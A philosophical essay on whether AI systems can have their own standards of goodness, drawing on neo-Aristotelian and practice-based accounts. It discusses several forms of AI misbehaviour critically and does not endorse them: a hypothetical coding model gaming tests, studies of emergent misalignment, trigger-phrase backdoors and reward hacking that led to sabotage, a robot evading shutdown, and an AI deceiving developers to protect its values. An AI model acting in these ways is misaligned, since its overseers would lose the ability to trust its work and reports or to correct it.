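They call this kind evaluation. It works only if the features that make something a K differ from those that make it a good K. If a thing had to keep accurate time to be a watch, there could be no bad watches. Kind evaluation also differs from judging how typical something is. A stone the size of a golf ball is an atypical pebble, because it is almost too big to be one, but there is nothing wrong with it.

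The source of step 2 varies. For artefacts, it is what a maker or user intends or expects. A plastic bag made for groceries becomes an ice pack when somebody fills it with ice, and it is a bad ice pack if it leaks. The intention counts only if the object comes close enough to doing the job for the expectation to be reasonable. A pair of sunglasses cannot process information, so it doesn't count as even a bad computer. For rabbits, step 2 comes from how rabbits stay alive and breed. For moral judgments, Crane and Sandler think the relevant kind is "human moral agent", a human who can ask whether an action is justified, rather than "human being". Moral agents are supposed to use their practical rationality well. A baby is a human being but not yet a moral agent, so it is neither virtuous nor vicious.

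In a note, Crane and Sandler add that artificially intelligent moral agents are possible. Nothing in their four steps requires X to be alive, so their argument avoids the dispute about whether a machine could have a life form in Thompson's sense. A simple AI could be a good or bad coding tool, and an AI that could weigh reasons would also be supposed to weigh them well.

Foot could answer that the pattern covers too much. It applies to toasters, and a toaster that burns the bread has not ignored a reason. So evaluating an AI as a member of its kind explains how it could be defective, but is not enough to explain how it could reason badly. Crane and Sandler would say that an AI must also be able to think about what is justified. They base their account of good human reasoning partly on facts about humans, such as their dependence on one another. An account of good reasoning for an artificial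 moral agent would need a different source for those details.

### A language that matter can speak

Thompson's comparison of a life form to a language helps show how a form of life could have designers. He suggests that a life form is like "a language that physical matter can speak", although he admits that this takes the comparison too far. A linguist describes a language the way Thompson's naturalist describes the umbrella jelly. She classifies people as speakers of it, records in a timeless present tense what its words mean, and uses that record to work out what somebody is saying now. She can then judge whether a particular statement is true and, if her theory becomes complete enough, state under what conditions any sentence of the language is true.

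Engineers might write an AI's form of life, much as some people have designed languages. L. L. Zamenhof published Esperanto in 1887, with a short grammar and a list of words. Although he invented the rules, people who learn the language can make mistakes in it, and later speakers added thousands of words he never thought of. By analogy, an AI could fail to meet the standards of its form even though engineers wrote them.

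AI models do not reproduce as animals do, but Thompson notes in a footnote that a theological theory might suggest other ways for a life form to arise. Engineers who train models to fit a written plan would be like a smaller-scale version of a creator who works from an idea.

He seems willing to exclude in advance only a "logically private" life form, which could belong to just one material bearer. This does not rule out AI models. A trained model consists largely of its weights, the numbers adjusted in training, and a company can copy them onto thousands of machines. Even a model that had only ever run on one computer could run on another.

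Passing the test doesn't prove that the copies share a form of life, since a million identical toasters would pass it too. The copies also make it unclear what counts as an individual, because when the same weights answer a thousand users at once, there might be one individual or a thousand. Thompson accepts some unclarity here. He doesn't expect sharp boundaries between life forms, just as we don't give up the idea of a language because it's hard to say whether two dialects are one language or two. It might be similarly unclear whether a model and a slightly retrained successor share a form of life.

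Thompson's example of the animal with pink fur sets a more serious limit on this view. God wanted the animal to have the fur, but that wish did not change what the fur did in the animal's life. So even a creator has to make creatures that live in a certain way to supply their form, and wanting them to live that way isn't enough. If designers supply an AI's form of life, the same should hold for them, and the wording of their plans can matter only through its effect on what they make.

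### Basl's teleo interests

Someone may accept all this and still object that the standard belongs to the designers, not the machine. Basl offers a reply in *Machines as Moral Patients We Shouldn't Care About (Yet)*. He distinguishes psychological interests, which require attitudes such as liking or dreading something, from what he calls teleo interests, which require only parts and processes organised towards ends. A maple tree has no attitudes, but pouring acid on it is bad for it because its leaves and roots can no longer function. Machines also have parts organised towards ends, and Basl thinks this is even more obvious than it is for trees.

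Basl answers the objection that a machine's ends derive from ours in much the same way as the case of the child whose parents shape what it wants. A field of corn exists only because people have a use for it, yet a drought is bad for the corn even if the farmer has abandoned the field. And nobody can fully explain modern dogs without mentioning what early humans wanted from them. Basl concludes that if organisms without feelings have teleo interests, machines without feelings have them too. He calls this the Comparable Welfare Thesis. It is a conditional, so a person who thinks that nothing is good or bad for a maple can accept it and still deny that either such organisms or such machines have interests.

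Basl nevertheless says people may recycle their computers with impunity. He argues that conflicts are rare because people mostly use machines for their intended purposes, and that legitimate psychological interests always outweigh teleo interests. For example, a person who doesn't want children may have an operation that stops a healthy reproductive system from working. Biologists could also grow and destroy a million trees if this taught them something important about the origins of plant life and had no other bad effects. Basl admits that his argument will do little to change the mind of a reader who objects to the tree experiment.

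Basl also considers whether current machines might have psychological interests after all. He sees no evidence that they do, and adds that if they did, we would have no idea what they liked or hated. He thinks we have an excuse for ignoring interests that we could not possibly discover. Similarly, if a woman buys a car after careful thought and later kills a president who runs out in front of it, her purchase may have had terrible results, but nobody should hold her responsible for buying the car.

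Basl's examples are chess computers, IBM's Watson and Apple's Siri, and he dismisses Siri's apparent likes and dislikes because programmers put them there. That reply doesn't directly apply to current language models, because nobody wrote the sentences they produce about their preferences. But a system trained on human writing would probably talk this way whether or not it had attitudes, so the talk is weak evidence that it has them. Basl's excuse is also weaker if researchers can find out more about what goes on inside these systems than he supposed.

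His argument bears on standards as well as welfare. It implies that a machine can have ends of its own without being alive or conscious, even if people gave it those ends. There is hardly any doubt about a corkscrew's end, but a trained model's is harder to identify because its designers write down one thing, its training may reward another, and the model may end up doing something else.

### Three candidates for the standard

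Suppose a company specifies only that its coding model should fix bugs. During training, the model gets a reward whenever its code passes a set of automatic tests. Engineers then give it 1,000 hard tasks (all numbers here are invented). It fixes the bug in 850, reports that it has failed in 70, and games the tests in the other 80, for instance by recognising the test inputs and returning the expected answers while leaving the bug in place.

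Whether the model is defective depends on which facts fix its form.

| What fixes the form | What a good model does | The 80 gamed tasks | The 70 admitted failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| The written specification | Fixes bugs | Defective | Also fall short |
| What training rewarded | Passes tests | Sound | Defective |
| What the model usually does | Whatever is usual for it | Odd, but not defective | Odd, but not defective |

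Judging the model by its specification gives the verdict most users would want on the gamed tasks, and it is the closest match to how we judge watches. But a specification can be a very poor fit for the thing it describes. If the company had written that the model should cure diseases, and the model could only repair code, it would resemble the sunglasses that someone had mistaken for a computer. A specification can set a standard only for a model that comes reasonably close to meeting it.

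Our coding model comes close, but its specification is incomplete. Under it, gaming a test and honestly reporting failure are both just ways of not fixing a bug. The company would need to add something about honesty to explain why gaming the test is worse.

A defender of the reward standard can compare training with natural selection and say that the purpose of a model's habits is whatever earned them a reward. But this has a strange result. Suppose a second version of the model fixes the same 850 bugs and honestly reports failure on the other 150 tasks. It passes 850 sets of tests and the first version passes 930, so by this standard the honest version is the worse specimen, much as a lion counts as defective for sparing the cubs.

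The history of rewards may not even determine a single standard. If most of the code that passed during training really did fix the bug, then training rewarded both fixing bugs and gaming the tests. Both habits exist because they led to rewards, so the history gives no ground for calling either one a malfunction. The engineers did reward passing tests only because they wanted working code, but citing that fact appeals to their intentions again and so gives up the idea that the reward sets the standard.

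A standard based on usual behaviour doesn't rely on intentions or history, but if "usual" means only "frequent", it isn't a standard. By Thompson's rule, a departure from it would be odd, not defective. The frequencies also depend on how we group the tasks. The model gamed the tests in 8% of all hard tasks, but in 80 of the 150 tasks (about 53%) where it did not fix the bug. A naturalist might therefore write, "When the coding model cannot find the bug, it games the tests", which would make the honest reports of failure the exceptions.

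In a better version of this third idea, a monograph on the coding model, like the one on the umbrella jelly, would need to describe dispositions that fit together and explain what the model does, however often it does it. Gaming the tests would be a defect if "it fixes bugs" explained the rest of the model's behaviour and gaming interfered with that, but not if bug-fixing and gaming both came from a single drive to get tests to pass. This version is the most faithful to Thompson, but it requires the model to have a reasonably unified character.

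### What developers write down

Real specifications are much longer than "fix bugs". OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, calls the Model Spec a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. The new version has five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI says it made the change because models now take more consequential actions and need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

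The division of labour resembles the layers of purpose that Fourie found in AI systems. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Model Spec, sets boundaries and trains models to respect them. Developers direct applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and the developer. So the same model may be a good tutor in one application and a bad one in another, while OpenAI's values apply in both.

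*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new Spec calls the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant", a change that fits the idea of a written form of life well. "Assistant" names a job that a human being can hold, like "burglar" in Geach's example, whereas "GPT" names a kind of thing. Geach's point was that the noun determines which standard applies, though changing the noun doesn't create a form of life.

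The Spec still has much in common with a job description. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage about a user about to send an angry email. GPT may point out that the user might regret it, but should not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has made. It should also support human attempts to correct it or shut it down. Earlier in the year, *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) had explained that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's goal, not one it wants models to pursue autonomously. The form OpenAI describes is thus that of a thing whose main excellence is serving other people's ends well.

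Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's values as "principles and rules of action" and contrasts them with the emphasis on character and virtue in Claude's constitution. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic says it generally prefers cultivating good values and judgment to imposing strict rules, though it keeps a few absolute prohibitions and asks Claude to give priority to human oversight for now. Anthropic also explains that it uses the word "constitution" partly in the sense in which a person has a constitution, a basic nature from which character comes. This comes very close to claiming that the company is writing a form of life.

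Both documents nonetheless reverse the order of a naturalist's monograph. Thompson's expert first describes how the umbrella jelly lives and then uses that description as a standard, correcting the monograph if she finds that she has miscounted the tentacles. Developers start with the standard and train a model to meet it, and they usually correct the model when it behaves differently. A specification is therefore a plan, and it becomes a natural history only if training succeeds.

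凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report based on a Reuters story, reports OpenAI's statement that its current models do not fully reflect the updated Spec and that it is exploring new training methods. Some failure is compatible with having a form of life, as jellyfish have one even though most of their eggs die. But a sentence in the Spec that had no effect on training would not explain how GPT behaves.

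The revision also shows an odd consequence of a purely written standard. Mowshowitz notes that "love humanity" and "be curious" used to have whole sections in the Spec, and that the update cut them back as matters of style. He regrets this, because he doesn't think loving humanity is a matter of style. If the text alone fixed the form, a model that showed little curiosity would have become less defective when the Spec was updated, without any change in its weights or conduct. Artefacts can change status this way. In Crane and Sandler's example, a broken clock becomes a good "will return at" sign when it is hung on a shop door. But a blind owl would still be defective if someone edited the description of owls in a textbook.

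Some Aristotelians think an AI cannot have moral virtue if others set its ends. In *Virtue in the Machine*, Gounaris, Kosteletos and Kolliniati (2025) follow Aristotle in distinguishing functional virtues, such as an eye's seeing clearly, from intellectual and moral virtues. They are willing to attribute functional and intellectual virtues to AI systems, but they doubt that machines can have moral virtue, because it requires freedom of choice and a machine operates within ends that others have set in advance. They think a border-control system, for example, would lack the freedom to resolve a conflict between security and the duty to protect people seeking asylum.

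This objection would be stronger if the AI's ends were more definite. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's five values often conflict, so a model that follows them has to resolve some conflicts that nobody resolved for it in advance. This doesn't show that the model resolves them freely, but it does mean that its ends are predefined only in outline. A strict upbringing similarly leaves a child to work out what loyalty and honesty require when they conflict.

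Gounaris and colleagues propose judging the virtue of low-risk systems by how they behave in society over their lifetimes. A tutoring program could then count as virtuous without anyone asking whether it is literally moral. This is dangerous in a case like our coding model's, where an assessor who saw only that the code passed the tests would credit the model for the 80 tasks it gamed. To find the defect, she would have to know what the code was doing.

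### Whether training produces one character

A form of life needs dispositions that cohere, and experiments on emergent misalignment provide some evidence on whether models have them. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) took GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and trained it further on 6,000 coding examples in which a user asked for help and the reply contained an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. On eight selected questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, for example that AI should enslave human beings. The original model almost never did.

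The researchers also trained a model on the same insecure code, but in this version the user explained that the flaws were for a class on computer security. That model did not become hostile. So the effect depended on whether writing the code amounted to deceiving someone or helping a teacher. This resembles Thompson's claim that the same movement can be a different act in a different setting. The result suggests that the hostile model had linked secretly harming a user with other kinds of malice, as people do when they infer bad character from a single betrayal.

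But the character was far from complete. About 80% of the answers to the same eight questions were not misaligned, and because the researchers had selected those questions, we can't infer from the 20% how the model would behave in ordinary use. In another version of the experiment, the examples contained flaws only when the request included a trigger phrase. The resulting model gave hostile answers when the phrase was present and otherwise seemed normal. A naturalist would have trouble deciding whether to describe one divided character or two characters that shared weights.

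In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied a case very close to the coding example. They gave a model information about how to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real coding tasks where the cheats worked. It learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to reason about malicious goals and to cooperate with people who had harmful aims. When they asked it to work on code for detecting this sort of cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases.

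If real models resemble this one, the 80 gamed tasks could be a sign of what else the model is disposed to do, which makes it more plausible to call them a defect of character. But when the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it kept cheating and did not develop the wider misbehaviour. Two models could therefore game tests equally often even though the gaming reflects a broader disposition to misbehave in only one of them, and counting gamed tests would not show which.

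After further training to behave well in conversation, the model behaved well in tests that resembled chat but continued to misbehave on tasks where it acted as an agent. A person who is kind at dinner and treacherous at work has a serious fault, but we can usually say something about what connects the two. The model's behavior seemed to depend on whether its training had covered that kind of prompt.

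Trained characters are also easy to change. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang et al., OpenAI, 2025) identifies patterns inside misaligned models that correspond to something like a toxic persona, and shows that strengthening or weakening them changes how the models behave. A few hundred examples of good behaviour were enough to restore a misaligned model. Since one pattern affected answers on many subjects, this supports the idea that a model's conduct has some internal organisation, but the ease of changing it counts against the idea that the organisation is stable.

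These experiments used older models, and later ones may have more settled characters, but the results still raise a difficulty for the view that training fixes the form. Betley's insecure model might be a defective GPT-4o, like a deformed cross jelly, or the extra 6,000 examples might have given it a new form, making it a sound specimen of a nasty kind. Thompson's expert settled a similar doubt about her jelly by finding reefs full of others like it. Counting can't settle the question for the insecure model, because anyone with the weights could quickly make a million copies.

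Whether this model is defective depends on whose intentions set the standard. OpenAI never wanted a model like this, but Betley and colleagues wanted one for their experiment, and by their standard it worked well. The same weights can therefore be a defective product of one laboratory and a good research specimen in another, as is also true of broken clocks and plastic bags. Training clearly gives a model dispositions, and sometimes these form a recognisable character, but so far we have been able to say which of them are defects only by asking what somebody wanted the model for.

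## The view that self-maintenance or shared human practices supply the standards

A maker's wishes are an unstable basis for an AI's standards, because two laboratories can want different things from the same weights. By contrast, a heart that fails to pump blood is defective whatever anybody wants from it. Some philosophers of biology explain this by the heart's role in keeping the organism alive. If their explanation also covers machines, an AI might have standards that no company chose. An AI might instead take its standards from human practices it joins, such as mathematics or promising, which existed long before AI companies.

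### From a candle flame to a heart

Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, begin with a candle flame, which is much simpler than an organism. The flame vaporises wax, keeps the temperature high enough for burning, and sets up a current of air that brings in oxygen. These effects keep the flame burning, in a kind of loop that Mossio and his colleagues call closure. They argue that closure gives the flame's activity a standard. The flame must keep doing these things or it will go out, so the conditions of its existence are also the norms of its activity.

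A flame still has no parts with functions, because everything in it contributes to a single pattern. An organism makes many different structures, which help to maintain it in different ways. On the organisational account, a part has a function if it meets three conditions:

1. The part helps to maintain the system. The heart circulates blood, which carries nutrients to the cells and takes waste away.
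2. The system produces and maintains the part. The body grows the heart and keeps it alive.
3. The system also produces other parts that contribute in different ways, such as the lungs and kidneys.

The heart is there because it pumps, in the sense that if it stopped, the body would die and the heart with it. A heart that no longer pumps fails the first condition but meets the others, so it is dysfunctional. Oxygen helps maintain the body, but the body does not make it, so it is useful without having a function. A part can have a function without being indispensable. People can live without sight, but those who lose it have to find new ways of getting food and moving around.

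Mossio and colleagues look for the standard in how a system is organised now. Like Thompson, they deny that a claim about function is a claim about the past. Unlike Thompson's account, theirs implies that if lightning assembled a man in a swamp, his heart would have a function as soon as his body began to maintain it.

### Three machines

Mossio and colleagues expected their account to cover artefacts too, but left them for later work, so any application to AI is speculative. A language model on a company's servers seems to fail the second condition because it does not make or repair anything it runs on; technicians replace broken drives, and the company pays for the electricity.

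The result changes if we treat the whole company as the system. Customers pay for the model's answers, the company spends some of that money on maintaining the model, and other departments help keep the company going in other ways. The model then has a function, but only as part of the company, and the standard for it is whether it helps keep the company going. If flattery kept more customers than candour did, a flattering model would be working properly by that standard.

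A robot that repairs itself has a better claim to standards of its own. Suppose a robot built to paint cars can recharge itself and replace its worn joints. Joints from a factory would be more like food than like a heart, because the robot did not make them. If the robot made them from raw metal, its repair arm would come close to meeting all three conditions. A jammed arm would then be a defect even if nobody wanted the robot any more. But the robot's skill at painting would have no function unless painting helped keep it running, so the robot could be bad at the job it was built for without being defective by its own standard.

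Engineers could also let artificial organisms evolve. Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, argues that a moral agent must be autonomous and able to respond to moral reasons, and that designed systems generally aren't autonomous. Gudmunsen therefore recommends evolving agents with methods from artificial life, a field that studies lifelike processes in computers. For example, programs could copy themselves with small errors and compete for processing time. After many generations, the survivors might work in ways that nobody had planned. A routine that repaired a program's damaged code would have a function if the program in turn maintained that routine.

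The copying routine is harder to classify, because having offspring does not maintain the parent. Mossio and colleagues accept that this is also true of animals. They suggest that reproduction has its function in a larger self-maintaining system, such as a line of descent, but concede that they have not worked out a theory of such systems. Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011) returned to the problem in *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions*.

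Gudmunsen wants artificial moral agents partly because they could expose biases that all human beings share. He compares consulting more humans about these biases to "trying to dry yourself with a wet towel". To expose them, the agents need values of their own. But the more independent their values are, the less reason we have to expect those values to include justice. Gudmunsen thinks that evolved agents would probably respond to at least some moral reasons, and supports this with an account of how morality evolved in humans. Whether they would seems to depend heavily on the world they evolve in, since programs that compete for processing time might do better by stealing it than by sharing it.

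### Why survival is the wrong standard

Self-maintenance also has little to do with how well something reasons. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* describes agency along five dimensions: pursuing goals, acting without someone else's intervention, affecting the world directly, planning, and acting for reasons. A bacterium pursues goals in a minimal sense, because it reliably avoids harmful substances and so keeps itself intact, but it does not plan or act for reasons. An AI agent that spends a day looking for a software fault plans its work but does nothing to keep itself in existence. The organisational account therefore gives us a standard for the bacterium but none for the agent, whose reasoning we wanted to judge.

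Where the account applies to a machine, it supplies an alarming standard. If the self-repairing robot had a routine for evading people who tried to switch it off, that routine would have a function, as an immune system does. A disposition to let people switch it off would have no function unless it helped the robot last longer. The robot might keep its promises as long as doing so brought it spare metal, but the account would not treat breaking one as a defect when that was safer. The same standard would count against the farm boy who chose to die rather than join the SS.

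This objection applies to using Mossio and colleagues' theory to decide what an AI has reason to do, but not to what they say about hearts, since they offer a theory of functions rather than of ethics. Foot's account of plants and animals also started from self-maintenance and reproduction, but she needed to add human practical reason to explain justice.

Treating society as the self-maintaining system does not avoid the problem, because the survival of a group is no better a guide to justice than the survival of a robot. Honesty would have a function on this view, since an honest AI helps maintain the society that maintains it. But a secret policeman's efficiency would have a function too, since it helps maintain the regime that pays him. We would do better to ask what people in the group are doing together and what counts as doing it well.

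### "That by which this thought is thought"

When somebody judges that one has reason to keep a promise, it is not obvious whether the judgment covers only the people in her town or also covers Martians. Thompson answers that it may apply wherever we find "that by which this thought is thought". He means the human life form, which on his view makes her thought a thought at all. So the judgment applies to all human beings and only to them.

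His phrase suggests an argument about AI that he does not make himself:

1. A practical thought applies to anything that shares that by which people think it.
2. People think about promises, proofs and apologies by means of a language and practices that they learned from others.
3. Language models learned the same language from human writing, and they use it to work within human institutions.
4. So human practical thoughts apply to language models too.

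The second step departs from Thompson, who was talking about a life form, not a language. He would also point out that his twin humans speak a language just like English, which he still counts as a different language. But the two planets resemble each other by coincidence, whereas a model's English comes from ours.

Thompson's notes also give the argument some support. He distinguishes a practice from the community that carries it on, just as he distinguishes a life form from the creatures that bear it. He also thinks sentences about practices have a distinctive kind of generality. For instance, "the bishop moves diagonally" is not a report of what most chess players do with their bishops. If a practice is distinct from the people who now engage in it, we can't assume that only human beings could engage in it.

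The argument still needs an account of how anyone comes to grasp practical truths by learning particular local practices. Thompson calls this a "very difficult problem" even for human beings and leaves it for another occasion.

### Goods internal to a practice

Alasdair MacIntyre offers part of an answer in *After Virtue* (1981). He imagines an adult who wants to teach chess to a clever seven-year-old with no interest in the game. The adult offers candy for playing and more for winning. While the child plays only for candy, he has every reason to cheat if he can get away with it. In time, he may come to enjoy the analysis and imagination that chess requires. MacIntyre calls these goods internal to chess, because people can get them only by playing chess or something very like it. Candy, money and fame are external goods, which people can get in other ways. If the child cheats once he cares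 about the internal goods, he defeats himself, not his opponent.

MacIntyre argues that people need honesty, justice and courage to achieve the internal goods of any practice. They have to accept criticism, for example, and recognise when someone else has done better.

The coding model that gamed its tests was like the child who plays for candy. MacIntyre can explain why gaming the tests was worse than an honest failure without mentioning what the company wanted. Programmers try, among other things, to write code that works and that other people can rely on. A fake repair doesn't do that, and it would still be bad programming even if the company stopped caring.

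Peli Grietzer's February 2026 essay in The Gradient, *After Orthogonality*, applies MacIntyre's idea to AI. Grietzer thinks that rational people do not direct their actions at final goals, and that rational AIs shouldn't either. They should fit their actions into practices, following the formula "promote x x-ingly". The main example is the mathematician Terence Tao's observation that good mathematics tends to lead to more good mathematics, because it gives others something to build on. Mathematicians therefore promote mathematics chiefly by doing it well. A scientist who spread his theories by fraud and bribery, even with the best intentions, would damage the process that lets other scientists correct him.

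Grietzer states the idea more exactly for qualities such as honesty. An agent gives each possible action *a* a value:

V(*a*) = f(the honesty of *a*) + g(the expected honesty of the agent's later actions, given *a*)

Both functions have a maximum, and g's is lower. Suppose f runs from 0 to 10 and g from 0 to 4. A flat lie that guaranteed a lifetime of honesty would score at most 4, while a completely honest act would score at least 10, so the agent would never tell the lie. But it might choose a slightly less frank answer, scoring 9 on f, if this made honesty much easier later. If that answer earned the full 4 points on g, its total would be 9 + 4 = 13, which beats a perfectly frank answer that scored 10 + 1 = 11.

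An AI that simply maximised its lifetime honesty might deceive its developers now to stop them from making it less honest later. Grietzer's rule forbids this, so it limits the kind of self-protection that the organisational account would count as a function.

The approach has more trouble with what an AI does outside a practice. An AI mathematician might want to take over the planet to get more computing power. Grietzer thinks mathematics plausibly has natural boundaries that exclude this, but admits they are hard to draw, since human mathematicians also have to buy pens and take the bus to work. The essay therefore adds "support practices", such as raising money or maintaining equipment, with standards of their own. The problem remains, however, because an AI marriage counsellor on Mars could give one couple excellent help while stripping the Earth for computing power.

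Grietzer finally answers that kindness, honesty and respect are also practices, and that they apply to everything else an agent does. This seems right, but then the objection to stripping the Earth comes from kindness rather than from mathematics or marriage counselling. The formula also does not settle which qualities to promote. Intimidation can spread by intimidation, and Grietzer concedes that some forms of "anti-excellence" promote themselves.

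### Participant or imitator

A practice's standards apply to moves within it, whoever makes them. A proof with a gap is a bad proof even if a parrot recites it. But the parrot has no reason to fix the gap, and an actor who plays a surgeon has no reason to finish the operation. The standards of human practices give an AI reasons only if it takes part in those practices rather than just imitating people who do.

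Learning from text looks more like imitation. Someone who had read thousands of old letters could write a convincing promise without ever having made one. In remarks published by the Carnegie Council (2022), the philosopher Shannon Vallor says that the Buddhist, Confucian and Aristotelian traditions all hold that people become virtuous only through their own efforts at moral self-cultivation, in daily practices and habits. But engineers decided what a language model should become, without the model having set out to improve itself.

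This contrast is less sharp than it appears. Children also begin to behave well because adults insist on it, and during much of its later training a model attempts tasks and changes in response to the results, which is at least something like practice. But a child gradually takes charge of her own character, which a model whose weights stay fixed after training can do only in a limited way, for example by keeping notes about its mistakes.

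MacIntyre's story suggests a practical test: taking away the candy to see whether the child still plays fairly. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) propose a similar test of whether an AI acts from principles of justice or merely in accordance with them. Researchers could place it in simulated votes, sometimes in the majority and sometimes in the minority, and check whether it accepts fair rules when they work against it. They could also look inside the system to see whether the principle influences its decisions. Nobody can run such experiments on a human being. But an AI may notice the test and behave better than usual.

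Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think current language models analyse moral questions well but are "deeply inconstant" in what they do. This inconstancy is some evidence of imitation, but not conclusive evidence, since apprentices are inconstant too.

The answer may also differ from one practice to another. An AI can contribute to mathematics even if it doesn't care about the subject, because mathematicians can build on its theorems whatever its reasons for proving them. Promising requires more. If a chatbot promises to ask about your exam tomorrow and then keeps no record of the conversation, it has produced the words of a promise but cannot keep it. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar similarly look for persons only among AI systems with memory, stable dispositions and continuing commitments. If such a system remembered the exam and asked about it, even when another task would have earned it more reward,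 it would be much harder to dismiss as an imitator.

An AI that took part in promising would have the reason "I promised", but it might lack the need that Anscombe thought lay behind the practice if it could copy itself whenever it wanted help. It could perhaps give up promising as a man can give up duelling. Human beings cannot give up human life in that way, so Foot's reasons are harder to escape than reasons that come only from a practice.

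### An AI's own conception of the good

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar are more interested in whether an AI could have its own view of which ends are worth pursuing than in whether it shares human ends. They start from the political philosopher John Rawls, who counts someone as a person, for the purposes of political justice, if they have two capacities. One is a sense of justice, which enables them to cooperate on fair terms. The other is the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good, a view of what makes their life go well.

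They argue that neither capacity requires sentience, the ability to have experiences that feel good or bad. An artist can devote herself to her work without caring whether it makes her happy, so a conception of the good need not mention feelings. A non-sentient AI could in principle aim to learn as much as possible or to help people in need, and things would go better for it if it succeeded and worse if it failed. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar do not think any present system has the two capacities, or that future ones will acquire them without deliberate effort.

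A critic might object that achievements an AI feels nothing about cannot be good for it. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reply that people normally raise this worry to stop philosophers from telling others what is good for them, and that rejecting an AI's considered view of its own good just because it isn't sentient would be paternalistic in the same way. A critic might also object that training, rather than the AI, determined what it values. The two reply that education and culture also narrow what humans find appealing, but people can still revise the views they grew up with, and an AI with the same ability would be no worse off.

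The charge of paternalism is a good reply to someone who appeals only to the AI's lack of feeling, but it concerns who has the authority to decide, not whether the decision is good. Foot could agree that nobody should interfere with a person who lives for fashion and still think he is wasting his life.

The difference matters for an AI that cares only about paperclips. Rawls's framework seems to allow this as a conception of the good, provided the AI also has a sense of justice and makes its paperclips on fair terms with everyone else. It might even be entitled to a share of society's resources to make them. An AI that would cheat or kill for paperclips lacks a sense of justice and so would not count as a person. This explains why we need not respect its plans as we would a fellow citizen's, but it does not explain why the AI would have any reason to change them.

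Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also do not expect human principles to fit artificial persons unchanged. Such persons could split into many copies, merge again and restore themselves from backups, so it would be unclear how many votes they should have. They might not need our cooperation the way we need one another's. We might find it very hard to see things from their standpoint, while a system trained on centuries of human writing could probably reason quite well about ours. Such a system could understand why people keep their promises and still have to work out whether the same reasons apply to itself, since it lives so differently.

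## Whether a kind, natural or designed, can itself be bad

An AI might have standards of its own, and those standards might be terrible. For example, there could be a kind of machine whose whole way of life is making paperclips. It mines iron, draws it into wire, bends the wire, and builds more machines like itself. If goodness is always goodness of a kind, such a machine is good when it melts down a city's bridges for paperclips, and defective if it spares them out of pity for the people who cross them.

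Neo-Aristotelians could avoid this conclusion by showing that no such kind is possible, or they could accept it and explain why it is less shocking than it sounds. Their critics think the conclusion shows that the theory is missing something. They hold that a kind can itself be bad, and that being a good member of a bad kind is not admirable.

### A creature made to be ignorant

Mark Murphy makes this criticism in *God and Moral Law* (2011). He imagines a lesser god who designs a being to be ignorant, friendless and blind to beauty. Given that design, learning something or making a friend would be a defect in the creature. But Murphy thinks nobody would admire it just for being ignorant. Ignorance can have good effects, such as keeping someone from looking like a threat to a dictator, but that doesn't make it good in itself. Murphy, a theist, concludes that a thing's kind fixes only part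 of its goodness, and that the rest comes from being like God in the ways open to its kind.

Chan (2022), in *An Ebola-Like Microbe and The Limits of Kind-Based Goodness*, agrees that meeting the standards of one's kind isn't enough for goodness, but he rejects Murphy's example of the lesser god's creature. He argues that for an Aristotelian, to be a horse is to do what horses do, so a kind's function must be an activity. Even "the tiger has four legs" is perhaps best understood as a remark about how tigers hunt and defend themselves. Ignorance is only a lack of knowledge, not an activity, so no kind could have it as a function, and an Aristotelian may dismiss the creature as impossible.

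This seems too quick. The god could give the creature activities that would leave it as ignorant and friendless as before, such as wiping its own memory every night and driving away anyone who came near.

### Destruction for its own sake

Chan's replacement is a microbe that spreads as well as the Ebola virus and does as much damage. It disables an animal's early defences and then destroys its blood vessels. Chan gives the microbe its own metabolism because viruses rely on their hosts for this and so may not count as living things. The microbe's most important feature is that part of its function is to destroy organisms just for the sake of destroying them, whereas a rabbit destroys carrots in order to eat them.

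By the standards of its kind, the microbe does well when it ravages a herd of deer. Chan says we know by intuition that it is bad. Any food the carcasses gave scavengers would be only a useful side effect. The destruction itself is part of what makes the microbe a good specimen, as giving to others is part of what makes someone a generous human being.

The example is a problem only for those who think that all goodness is goodness of a kind. Chan argues that Foot was one of them. In "Utilitarianism and the Virtues" (1985), she denied that the phrase "a good state of affairs" has any clear meaning by itself, and allowed it only as a description of what a benevolent person aims at. She can still say that the microbe is bad for deer, which is a judgment of secondary goodness. Chan makes the stronger claim that the microbe would be bad in itself.

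Foot could also reject the example more simply. In plants and animals she counts only what contributes to self-maintenance or reproduction, so pointless destruction would have no more bearing on whether a creature is good of its kind than the rustling of leaves has for a tree. Chan answers that Foot already makes an exception for human beings. People can survive and have children without understanding a story or laughing at a joke, but Foot considers them deprived. If human life has ends beyond survival and reproduction, the life of some unknown creature might too, and Chan sees no reason why destruction couldn't be one of them.

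Foot's exception doesn't obviously extend that far. She included stories and jokes because a person without them is missing something. It is hard to say what a microbe would be missing if it fed and divided normally but never destroyed anything it didn't need to. The exception is more plausible for a being that can plan. A machine that had organized everything it did around making paperclips for years might be deprived if it could no longer make any.

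### Lott's reply and Chan's answer

Male elephant seals sometimes fight to the death over mates, and William FitzPatrick argued that a benevolent designer would not have made them that way. Lott replies that FitzPatrick is looking at the life form "from without". To judge that a particular seal is sound, we need to know how seals live, but we don't need to think it good that they live that way. On Lott's view, nobody can judge a life form bad from a standpoint outside every life form.

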